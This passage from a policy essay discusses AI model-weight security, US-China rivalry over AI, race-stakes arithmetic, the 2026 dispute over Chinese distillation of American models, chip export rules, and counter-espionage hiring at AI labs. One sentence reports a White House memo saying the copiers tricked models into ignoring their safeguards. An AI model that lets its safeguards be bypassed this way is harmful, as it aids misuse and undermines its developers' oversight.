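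But Anthropic did not use that power to keep its models out of foreign networks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote of using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries". In a later statement, Anthropic listed "cyber operations" among the military work it was proud to support and said its only concerns were the two uses it had refused. Even when announcing Project Glasswing, a defensive program, it called for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. This position is inconsistent with non-offensive defense, though it is consistent with the view that democracies may spy on their rivals, as most governments do.

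A lab that did refuse would face heavy pressure. The order of June 12 showed that the government could halt a major product within days of its launch, and RUSI doubts that a company already labeled a supply chain risk has much leverage to refuse further requests. The government could also use other companies' models. The Pentagon has already replaced Claude with them in nearly all of its systems, and it recently adopted a version of a Google model within four days of its commercial release. If one lab refuses, American offensive capability falls only by the difference between that lab's model and the next best one. That difference may have been large in April, but if Anthropic's forecast is right, competitors will catch up within a year.

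A lab could therefore forgo offensive use of its models, though it would lose something, but this would not make its country's posture non-offensive. It would still change what the lab's security protects, and so what a rival can reasonably infer from that security. The easiest step for Anthropic would be to withdraw its engineers from the NSA. It chose to send them, and their presence makes it very hard to argue that the company's security has nothing to do with espionage.

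A limit that covered every American lab would have to come from the government, probably in exchange for a similar limit from China. This may be more likely than it sounds. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some Chinese officials have privately begun to discuss forms of arms control for AI, though nobody knows how it would work. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said that China seemed more interested in talking about AI than about nuclear weapons or missile defense, because it recognized "a gap in capability that may play to our strengths".

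## Guarding models to keep a lead or to stop their spread

Two governments could build the same sealed rooms and screen staff in the same way, one to stay ahead of a rival and the other to keep dangerous models away from anyone who might misuse them, whether a hostile state, a criminal gang or a terrorist group. The rival has much more to fear from the first government, but the security measures it can see from outside are the same.

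### Why American writers want the locks

Five publications from 2024 and 2025 call for better protection of AI models but differ on its purpose. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for drastic security at American labs in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. That December, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar et al., 2024) proposed that the United States and its allies prepare together for hostile uses of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presented a plan modeled on nuclear deterrence. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Two weeks later, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that the government was still leaving too much to the companies.

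| Source | Whom to keep out | View of a lasting lead | What to do with the time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | China first; also Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists | Essential, ideally one to two years | Safety research and new defenses, but also military predominance |
| Zelikow and colleagues | Hostile governments and "the worst people" | A "democratic advantage" shared with allies | Study the threats and prepare countermeasures |
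| Hendrycks and colleagues | Terrorists, and insiders who might leak a model | Oppose a monopoly by any state | Hold a standoff, then develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision |
| White House | Foreign competitors | The declared goal | Set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits |
| Arnold | China, then Russia | Mainly wants to deny one to China | No particular plan |

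Aschenbrenner wants a lead for two purposes that a rival would see very differently. The first is safety, because a country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months making sure that a superintelligent system was under control, while a country one or two months ahead could spare no time. The second is the "economic and military predominance" of the United States and its allies. The same lead would serve either purpose, and securing the models does not commit a government to using that lead for safety.

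Arnold fears that China will build human-level AI first, by its own efforts or by theft, and gain a "strategic monopoly on global power". A Chinese strategist could write the same about the United States and quote President Trump, whose statement at the front of the White House plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Analysts at CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also wanted the United States to extend its advantage, but saw a tension in publicly calling for dominance. The Institute for Security and Technology, whose task force is drafting the SL5 standard, welcomed the plan's emphasis on preventing model theft. A foreign reader would therefore find the case for purely protective controls in a plan for technological dominance.

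Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to caring only about spread, so they ask for less security. They want labs to secure models against well-funded terrorists and employees who would publish a model on principle, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. They argue that keeping out the most capable states could take years and would drive away talented staff, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They also think it would make a frightened rival more likely to attack.

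The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* is still far from non-offensive defense. It relies on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power threatens to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and it urges states to expand their ability to carry out cyberattacks for this purpose. A state could follow this advice in full and have modest security, no wish for a monopoly and a large capacity to attack its rival's data centers. A state that guards its models because it fears their spread is less ambitious, but its posture can still be offensive.

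Zelikow and colleagues describe their program as defensive, and in several ways it is. They would keep civilian institutes in the lead. They compare the work to a base camp and leave open whether governments should go on to the summit, which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything. But the program would also train models for their "capacity to do terrible harm", so that defenders could learn what an enemy might build. Vaccine researchers handle dangerous viruses for the same reason. An outsider would have trouble telling whether a government had built such a model to study it or to use it.

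More recently, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. A government worried about terrorists could adopt that position as easily as one worried about China. In September, Dagher (2026) had already made a proposal that concerns only China, urging policymakers in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* to stop American firms from selling training data to Chinese labs. Stopping these sales, like refusing to serve foreign customers, takes away something a rival could previously buy, but it would do little to stop criminals.

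### How better locks raise the stakes of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that theft makes a lead short-lived. If the loser of a race can steal the winner's model, it matters less who wins. Better security therefore raises the stakes of the race, which is awkward for anyone who wants to prevent theft.

Suppose two countries race to build a powerful model. The winner's outcome is worth W and the loser's is worth L, unless the loser steals the model, which happens with probability p. Theft makes the two countries equal, and each then gets E. A country can expect (1 − p)W + pE if it wins the race and (1 − p)L + pE if it loses. The difference is what it has at stake:

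Stake = (1 − p)(W − L)

E drops out because a country gets it after a theft whether it won or lost. With invented values of 10 for W and −10 for L, the stake is 0.2 × 20 = 4 if theft has an 80 percent chance of succeeding. If better security cuts that chance to 10 percent, the stake rises to 0.9 × 20 = 18.

The rival's stake also rises if only one country improves its security. Suppose a Chinese attempt to steal an American model now has a 10 percent chance of success, an American attempt to steal a Chinese one still has an 80 percent chance, and E is zero. China can expect 2 if it wins and −9 if it loses, so its stake is 11, up from 4, although it has changed nothing. The United States' stake is also 11, because it can expect 9 if it wins and −2 if it loses. If China then secures its own labs, perhaps with American help, the stake rises to 18 for both, though the contest becomes even again.

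Higher stakes should make both countries spend more. In a simple model, a country's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined spending. When both spend x, spending one more unit raises a country's chance of winning by about 1/(4x). Spending more is worthwhile until x reaches a quarter of the stake, so each country's spending would rise from 1 to 4.5. Real countries may increase their spending by less, because they can run short of chips, electricity or skilled researchers well before they have spent as much as they want.

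Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a state that fears a rival's project and can no longer steal the model may turn to more hostile acts. They rank the theft of weights and covert sabotage below open cyberattacks on data centers, and those below missile strikes. They compare invulnerable data centers to missile defenses, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972 so that each would remain open to retaliation. The comparison fits a data center buried deep underground better than it fits a limit on how fast data can leave a building, because the limit stops copying but leaves the building as easy to bomb as before.

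### Two replies

The formula for the stake leaves out how bad the race might be for everyone. Aschenbrenner worries most about a theft just as AI becomes able to do AI research by itself. China could use the stolen model to automate its research, and each side, fearing the other, would rush ahead and skip safety precautions. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) similarly argues that such a theft would leave American labs with no lead to use for safety work. If they are right, E is far below zero. The next table repeats the example with E at −8 and the same chance of theft in both directions.

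| Chance of theft | Winner of the race can expect | Loser can expect | Stake | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | −4.4 | −8.4 | 4 | −6.4 |
| 10 percent | 8.2 | −9.8 | 18 | −0.8 |

Security makes this race more intense but leaves the two countries much better off on average. The loser still does worse than it would have with weak security, so a country that expects to lose could accept every number in the table and still object to its rival's security measures.

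The reply also assumes that the winner will use its lead to be careful. Aschenbrenner would accept 10 percent slower research in exchange for security, but a government that has just seen the stakes rise has more reason to hurry, especially if it is unsure how far ahead it is. If it hurries, the value of W in the example is too high, and the safety argument for security is weaker.

The other reply is that labs race even when they are insecure. American labs are racing now, although a capable state can probably steal from them. Harjas points out that in July a security startup, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. If the risk of theft discouraged racing much, these labs would be in less of a hurry. But they also compete with one another for customers, and a theft by China would not end that competition. A government might also think it could win by having a superior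 model for a few months, before a thief could put a stolen copy to use.

The race could slow if people took weak security seriously enough. Harjas concludes that American labs should not push the frontier until they can keep out state hackers. Aschenbrenner foresees a choice between pressing ahead, which would hand the model to China, and waiting for better security, which might lose the lead. A lab that waited alone would lose ground to its American competitors, so the government would probably have to make the choice.

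The argument about stakes is correct, but it is a poor reason to leave models unguarded. The present race has causes that weak security does not remove, and a theft at the wrong moment could make the race far more dangerous. The argument does show that a rival can reasonably object even to purely protective security.

### Toner's case against non-proliferation

A government that mainly fears terrorists has a different problem, because securing models cannot keep a capability scarce for long. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a response to Hendrycks and colleagues. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Policies aimed at the frontier can focus on a few enormous computing clusters, while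 policies against terrorism must address a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, that more people can reach each year.

If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given capability about every eight months, a capability that costs $100 million in computing today would cost about $1.6 million in four years and about $24,000 in eight, even if chips got no cheaper. By then a terrorist group could afford to build the capability itself and would not need to steal the original model.

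Nuclear weapons have not become easier to make in this way. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough, so that inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that states could enforce it only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. AI chips are a similar bottleneck for training the world's best model, but not for matching an old one with eight chips in a basement.

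Toner proposes treating the period before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which society prepares for it. Governments could help power companies improve their defenses, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She supports limited efforts to delay a capability's spread, provided that people use the delay to prepare.

Project Glasswing works much like such a buffer, though a short one that a theft could have ended immediately. Toner's argument is therefore much stronger against permanent secrecy than against protecting the weights of a new model. It suggests that a government worried about misuse should value security for the months of delay it provides, and put at least as much effort into what happens during those months.

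Toner also limits her argument to misuse by people, and she is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. If several dangerous capabilities arrived within a year or two, the buffers might be too short to help. Stronger model security would then look better than she suggests, but mainly because every other defense would have become less effective.

### Telling the aims apart by conduct

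A government's statements about terrorists are weak evidence of its aims, so a rival has all the more reason to look at what the government does. Toner has found that people who argue for non-proliferation in public often admit, when she presses them, that they are at least as worried about AI takeover, and that they favor measures such as stopping China from stealing American models. She thinks some of them cite misuse as a "fig leaf" because it sounds more respectable.

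A government that fears spread wants its rival's models guarded too, since a copy stolen in Beijing is as dangerous as one stolen in San Francisco. If criminals have a 10 percent chance each year of stealing a model from the United States and the same chance of stealing one from China, the chance that they get at least one is 19 percent. Perfect American security would only reduce it to 10 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to encourage China to safeguard its AI chips, just as it wanted Russia to keep track of its nuclear material. A government that wants a lead would prefer its rival's models to be poorly guarded. Either government can call on a rival to improve its security without giving anything up, but helping the rival do so means giving up a chance to steal from it, so help is much better evidence that a government fears spread.

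The same government would also worry about criminals as much as about its rival, so its rules would depend on what people might do with a model, whatever their nationality. The June 12 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 instead restricted access by nationality, shutting out citizens of allied countries but not American criminals. The resulting worldwide shutdown lasted 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The order looks more like an attempt to keep an advantage than to stop misuse. But it may also have been a hasty use of the only tool available, which would make it weaker evidence of any settled aim.

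Policy on open models is another test of whether the aim is to keep a lead or to stop the spread, because anyone can download these models, including terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Zelikow and colleagues favor a presumption against releasing frontier weights until an independent body has evaluated them, since nobody can recall a released model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. FedScoop (2025) reported that the Trump administration instead encourages American companies to release open models, which it expects to become global standards and so to have "geostrategic" value.

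A government that encourages open models may still care about stopping dangerous ones from spreading, because many open models are too weak to be dangerous. Encouraging the release of models as dangerous as those it helps other labs lock up would be a sign that it doesn't care. Opposition to open models is harder to interpret. Zelikow and colleagues object that terrorists could remove the safeguards, that the Chinese military was using Meta's Llama 3, and that open models help competitors get around export controls. A government that cared only about its lead could support the same restrictions for the last two reasons.

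Toner's distinction between the frontier and a fixed level of ability suggests a further test of a government's motive, which is whether it keeps guarding a dangerous model after a better one has replaced it. A government that wants a lead can stop, since the old model no longer provides one, but a government that fears misuse has to continue until defenses have caught up or others can easily build an equal model. If Anthropic's first version of Mythos can still be used to break into hospitals, for instance, it still endangers patients after newer versions exist.

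These tests show which way a policy leans, but there may be no single intention behind it. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Toner said there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of American export controls on AI chips. Politicians could agree on measures that would hurt China without deciding what the measures were for. Lab security can attract a similar mix of supporters, including people who want dominance, people who fear terrorists and people who fear the AI itself. This makes it easier to win support for security measures, but a rival has to guess which of these groups will decide how to use the time those measures gain.

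## How China read American measures against model copying in 2026

In 2026, American labs and the US government accused Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale, and the Chinese government replied several times. Its replies are some evidence of whether a rival sees protection against copying as a bid for dominance. The evidence is indirect because the dispute was about copying models through their answers (distillation), not stealing their weights.

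### The accusations

Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could reach in a few months, so a lab would struggle to find such accounts by volume alone. It would have to notice that thousands of supposedly separate customers were working on the same project.

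In April the White House repeated the accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House's science and technology office. According to the memo, the copiers, most of them based in China, used proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricked models into ignoring their safeguards. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

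The most detailed accusation came on September 8, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory. They named the three companies that Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes them as saying that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker charge than acting on the government's orders.

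According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the companies allegedly reached the models through the labs' own services, cloud providers, resellers that obscure who the customer is, and gray-market proxies known as "transfer stations". Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions that their employers had bought in bulk.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. But Chen and Li (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, wrote that the agencies had provided no evidence. Both accounts could be accurate, because an advisory can make specific allegations without including the records that support them. The labs hold most of those records, and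 they compete with the companies they accuse. An outsider can reasonably believe that large-scale distillation took place without being sure how much each company did.

The agencies advised the labs to detect and block the campaigns, change the answers that suspected copiers receive, and share intelligence with one another. A lab can do all of this within its own service or by talking to other labs. None of it requires breaking into a Chinese company's network, although one of the agencies, the NSA, does break into foreign networks.

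### Measures to slow Chinese AI

One way to separate protection from denial is to ask whether a measure would affect a Chinese company that had never copied anything. Blocking fraudulent accounts would not affect such a company, but several other American measures announced in the same months would.

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16. Within about a week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Suppliers need a license to provide certain American goods to foreign organizations on the Entity List. Bessent's threat concerned copying, but Axios reported that the administration had already considered listing Chinese labs because of the risks of their open models. In October the government ordered federal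 civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies, whether or not there was evidence of copying.

The November rule on advanced chips went furthest. The United States had restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries' data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the new rule, in force since November 19, closes that gap. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for AI training, scores about 15,800, so about 760 would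 reach the threshold, far fewer than the many thousands that labs use to train frontier models.

Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. American companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

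The rule is explicitly meant to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, according to its official summary, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. The office exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, because it does not consider them the same threat. A company that had developed all its methods independently would face the same limit as one that had copied them all.

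### How closely the two were tied

The summary does not mention distillation, so the chip rule was not formally a punishment for it. The rule even removed an export classification for model weights, part of a Biden-era regulation that the government had never enforced. On paper, Washington treated protecting models and restricting chips as separate matters.

In practice, the same people and arguments connected the measures against distillation with the chip rule. Bessent threatened the distillers with sanctions, and his department wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chen and Li report that Bessent told an audience on the day of the advisory, "Beating China — there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." They also report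 that the agencies made a similar argument in the advisory, warning that distillation was helping Chinese models close the gap and strengthening military and cyberattack capabilities that China could use against the United States and its allies.

At least one lab's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, also connected the two. Rendall and colleagues quote his praise in August for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

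The chip rule and the campaign against distillation are also technically connected. Distillation still requires a training run, so a chip shortage slows copying along with original research. American officials can therefore defend the chip rule as a further barrier against distillation, but a Chinese official can just as easily see the campaign against distillation as one more barrier to Chinese AI, on top of the chip rule.

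### What the Chinese government objected to

The two fullest replies came from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), in July and September. On July 27, MOFCOM answered Bessent's threats by saying the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It said that Chinese companies were releasing models at nearly the same time as American ones, and that some Chinese models were ahead in certain abilities. It also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry awkwardly combined a flat denial with the argument that everyone does it.

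Neither argument is strong. A company can distill one American model while its rival is preparing the next, so releasing models at about the same time does not rule out copying. The complaint about double standards is stronger, because the technique is the same whoever uses it. But Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, while the American labs' terms of use forbid what the Chinese companies allegedly did.

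In September, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to a US cybersecurity advisory about protecting AI models. The ministry called the advisory further evidence that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power" and accused Washington of wanting only the United States to win (translated in Sinocism, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). At least in public, the Chinese government interpreted the advisory as part of a bid for dominance.

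Its specific complaints were mostly about other things.

| American measure | Would it affect a company that copies nothing? | Chinese government's response |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to detect copying, change answers and share intelligence | No, if labs identify copiers correctly | Rejected the accusation and the security agencies' involvement, without criticizing the three steps |
| Labs' refusal to serve customers in some countries | Yes | "Unfair terms" that abuse the labs' competitive advantages |
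| Threat to sanction companies that distill | No, if officials identify copiers correctly | "AI hegemonism"; a promise to respond to substantive harm |
| Ban on Chinese AI in civilian agencies | Yes | Strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition |
| Limits on remote use of chips | Yes | "Economic coercion"; a threat of countermeasures |

The complaint about the security agencies matters most for designing a protective program. The ministry objected that Washington was tying the interests of particular companies to national security and using "coercive state agencies" to interfere in ordinary business. That objection would have been harder to make against a lab that closed fraudulent accounts by itself. However, a Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied the government instead of suing because neither country's law was clear enough to support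 a case.

The objection to geographic limits comes closest to a complaint about protection itself. If the ministry meant what it said, a lab could cause less offense by looking for copying wherever it occurs than by refusing service to a whole country. But the lab would miss more copiers that way, especially if each one spreads its questions over thousands of accounts.

China threatened retaliation only over measures against its companies and trade. In September the ministry promised countermeasures if the United States moved to "contain and suppress" Chinese AI companies on the pretext of fighting distillation. In November it threatened countermeasures again over the chip rule, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported a similar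 warning from the foreign ministry. China did not threaten in any of these statements to retaliate if labs got better at catching copiers, though "contain and suppress" is vague enough to cover a mass closure of Chinese accounts.

### How much the statements reveal

The ministry may have stayed silent on the three steps less because it tolerates them than because it could hardly criticize the labs for catching fraudulent accounts while also denying that Chinese companies had run any. Its silence therefore does not show that China accepts protection and objects only to denial.

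Public statements are also weak evidence of what a government privately believes. A government would accuse Washington of seeking a monopoly whether it feared American dominance or merely wanted its companies to keep cheap access to American models. Some replies were nearly automatic. On September 9 the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations, while saying she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

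The strength of China's language is not a reliable guide to how damaging a measure was. The commerce ministry answered the September advisory, which did not cut anyone's access to chips, with a long attack on American hegemony. Its November statement on the far more damaging chip rule was short, did not mention hegemony and asked for consultation.

Chinese commentators largely repeated the ministry's case. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Chen and Li that Washington was treating commercial competition as a security matter to preserve its lead. Other experts in the article raised a less predictable concern, that mistrust could spread to safety testing if countries restricted contact between research institutions. Chen and Li support this with a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute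 its latest model for testing before release. The concern is reasonable, even though Chinese state media have an interest in publicizing friction between the United States and Britain, because independent tests are one of the few ways outsiders can learn what a guarded model can do.

### Fear of the models themselves

Chinese anxiety about American AI began well before the distillation dispute. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, traces it to the chatbot's success, which made China worry about falling behind in technology and about threats to its ideology and political system. The Chinese government responded by regulating generative AI at home while building its own capabilities. DeepSeek's success then alarmed the United States, and the competition intensified. Zeng calls this a security dilemma. It closely resembles the spiral Jervis described, though it started with a consumer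 product rather than a weapon.

If Zeng is right, China would have reason to worry about American labs even if they had no security, because it fears the models themselves. Better protection could make this worse by keeping the most capable models out of Chinese hands for longer. Zeng describes two fears, however, one about falling behind and one about ideology. A lab that refuses to serve China adds to the first, but it also keeps a foreign chatbot away from Chinese users, which a government concerned about ideology might welcome.

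Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. The September advisory partly fits their judgment of China, because companies that rely on copying American models are following those models and will not overtake them by copying alone. But a company can also use distillation to catch up cheaply and spend what it saves on getting ahead, so copying is also compatible with a plan to race later.

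If China is already racing as hard as it can, harsh American measures can do little to make it race harder. If it is not, a measure that looks like a bid for dominance could start the race it was meant to help the United States win. The chip rule carries much more of this risk than the milder advice to labs, because it limits what every large Chinese developer can build. Announcing both within ten weeks made it harder for Beijing to treat the advice as harmless.

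### From distillation to stolen weights

The Chinese government would have a weaker case against measures to secure weights. It could call distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, but it could hardly say that about copying files from a company's secured servers. It also could not complain about unfair terms for something that was never on sale. Its broader complaint would still apply, because securing weights does keep a model exclusive. In September the ministry accused Washington of turning AI into "the exclusive preserve of a handful of companies".

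The distillation dispute doesn't show which of these considerations would matter more in Beijing. The commerce ministry's statements in July, September and November did not mention weight security, so they don't provide direct evidence of how China would react to a standard like SL5. A lab that adopted such a standard would at least need less public backing from the US government than the labs needed against distillation, because stealing weights is plainly a crime in both countries and a lab can secure its own servers without asking the NSA to accuse anyone.

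## Telling counter-espionage at AI labs from intelligence-gathering

The Chinese commerce ministry objected to American security agencies' role in protecting AI models. The leading labs have been hiring people from those agencies. The new staff do counter-espionage, which means catching spies who target the lab. But many of them also know how to gather intelligence, which means secretly collecting information about a foreign state or company, usually from its own networks. A rival that sees a lab hire a former CIA officer has to guess which of these skills the lab wants.

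### The labs' programs

OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Constantin describes offices with turnstiles, closed-off "tented spaces" and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff.

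Former officials also hold board or advisory roles at both companies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. In 2025 Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, to its national security advisory council. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counter-espionage that year by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from 9 in 2025.

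The labs have good reason to worry about spies among their staff. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of planting a listening device in a conference room, and the Justice Department alleged that the engineer had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. A spy who gets hired can enter the lab's offices and log in to its systems without breaking in. Anthropic disclosed in its securities filing that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join.

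虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes the labs' job advertisements. OpenAI wants an investigator with a US security clearance and at least eight years' experience to run inquiries lasting months, check suppliers and work with law enforcement if necessary. Anthropic advertises an inward-facing job that includes sensitive interviews with staff, and an outward-facing one that involves tracking the hacking groups that target AI labs.

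A rival would ask most about a lab's tracking of foreign hacking groups, because there are two ways to do it. An analyst can study the traces a group left on the lab's own machines, or someone can break into the group's computers and watch it work.

### Why defenders break into foreign networks

American law forbids companies from breaking into an attacker's computers, even after a theft. Governments can, and Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains why such intrusions are dangerous even when the governments behind them mean no harm.

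A cyberattack on a particular power grid has to fit that grid's software, so the attacker needs to get inside long beforehand to study it and tailor the code. A state that only wants the option of attacking in some future war therefore has to break in during peacetime.

States also break into computers to protect themselves. In the 2000s the NSA was defending American networks against a group of Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. Buchanan recounts that the agency's defenders asked its own hackers for help, and they broke into five of the computers the group used to launch its operations. There they found the group's new tools and a list of future targets, which included senior White House officials. The NSA could feed such information into a system that automatically blocks attacks as they arrive. According to the agency's files, the system stopped an attempt to hack four of the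 most senior American military officers.

Finally, anyone who gets into an important network could do damage there. The attackers who wiped data at the oil company Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than a defender needs to keep watch. A country that discovers an intruder therefore cannot tell whether the intruder is only watching or has begun an attack. Buchanan fears that in a crisis its leaders will assume it is an attack.

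The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubted this last point in a review in *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018). He wrote that intrusions could cause wars by accident but so far had not. An intruder who is learning a great deal also has a reason not to jeopardize that by attacking. Buchanan conceded that no state had yet answered a cyberattack with an armed strike, but pointed to a 1998 break-in at American military networks. Senior officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were preparing a crippling attack, but the intruders were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who did it for fun.

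The record supports Lindsay's claim that intrusions rarely lead to war and Buchanan's claim that officials easily misread them. A misreading can cause trouble for an AI lab even without a war, because a government that mistakes the lab's security team for part of the CIA can respond by speeding up its own AI development or spying more.

Another reviewer, Rebecca Slayton, observed that an offensive intrusion differs from a defensive one largely in the intruder's intention. If so, a lab can reassure others only by pointing to something about its conduct, not by describing its purpose.

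### One operation with two purposes

An operation can also mix defensive and offensive aims, as the NSA's did when it broke into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone and internet equipment. Sanger and Perlroth (2014), in *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat*, described the operation from documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. American officials had long blocked Huawei from business deals in the United States because they feared its equipment would contain back doors for Chinese spies. The NSA's defensive aim was to find out whether the company had links to the Chinese army. But it also planned to exploit Huawei's products to enter the networks of other countries that bought them, for surveillance and, if the president ordered it, for attack.

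The agency collected far more than it needed to answer the question about the army. *The NYT on NSA's Huawei Penetration* (Goldsmith, 2014) quotes a Der Spiegel report that the agency obtained the secret source code of some Huawei products and could read much of the staff's email from January 2009 on, including the chief executive's. In one internal document, the agency complained of having "so much data that we don't know what to do with it".

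Source code is useful for both aims, since an engineer can search it for a Chinese back door or for a flaw that the NSA could use as its own back door. If Huawei's staff had caught the NSA copying the code, they could not have worked out which aim it had, and in fact it had both. An American official who called the operation a check on a risky supplier would have truthfully described only one of those aims.

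### Four questions about a lab's program

Any counter-espionage measure can be judged without relying on intentions, by asking where the lab collects information, about whom, who receives it, and whether the lab passes anything back to an intelligence agency. A measure is plainly protective if the lab collects information on its own premises and systems, about people who have or are seeking access to them, for its own security staff, and gives intelligence agencies nothing they could use abroad.

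| Measure | Where is the collection? | On whom? | Who receives the results? | What could go back to an agency? | Clearly protective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | At the lab | Staff and applicants | Lab security | Names of suspects; in the worst case, whole files | Yes, if the files stay at the lab |
| Network monitoring | On the lab's systems | Staff and intruders, but also customers | Lab security | Customers' conversations | Yes for staff and intruders; unclear for customers |
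| Shared threat reports | Mostly on the targeted labs' systems | Attackers | Other labs, agencies, sometimes the public | Evidence of attacks, including unknown software flaws | Mostly |
| Warnings drawn from foreign networks | Inside a foreign network | Foreign hackers, officials or companies | The lab, through an agency | Requests for more | Unclear |
| Former officials on boards | None | Nobody | Nobody | Informal help to old colleagues | Unclear |

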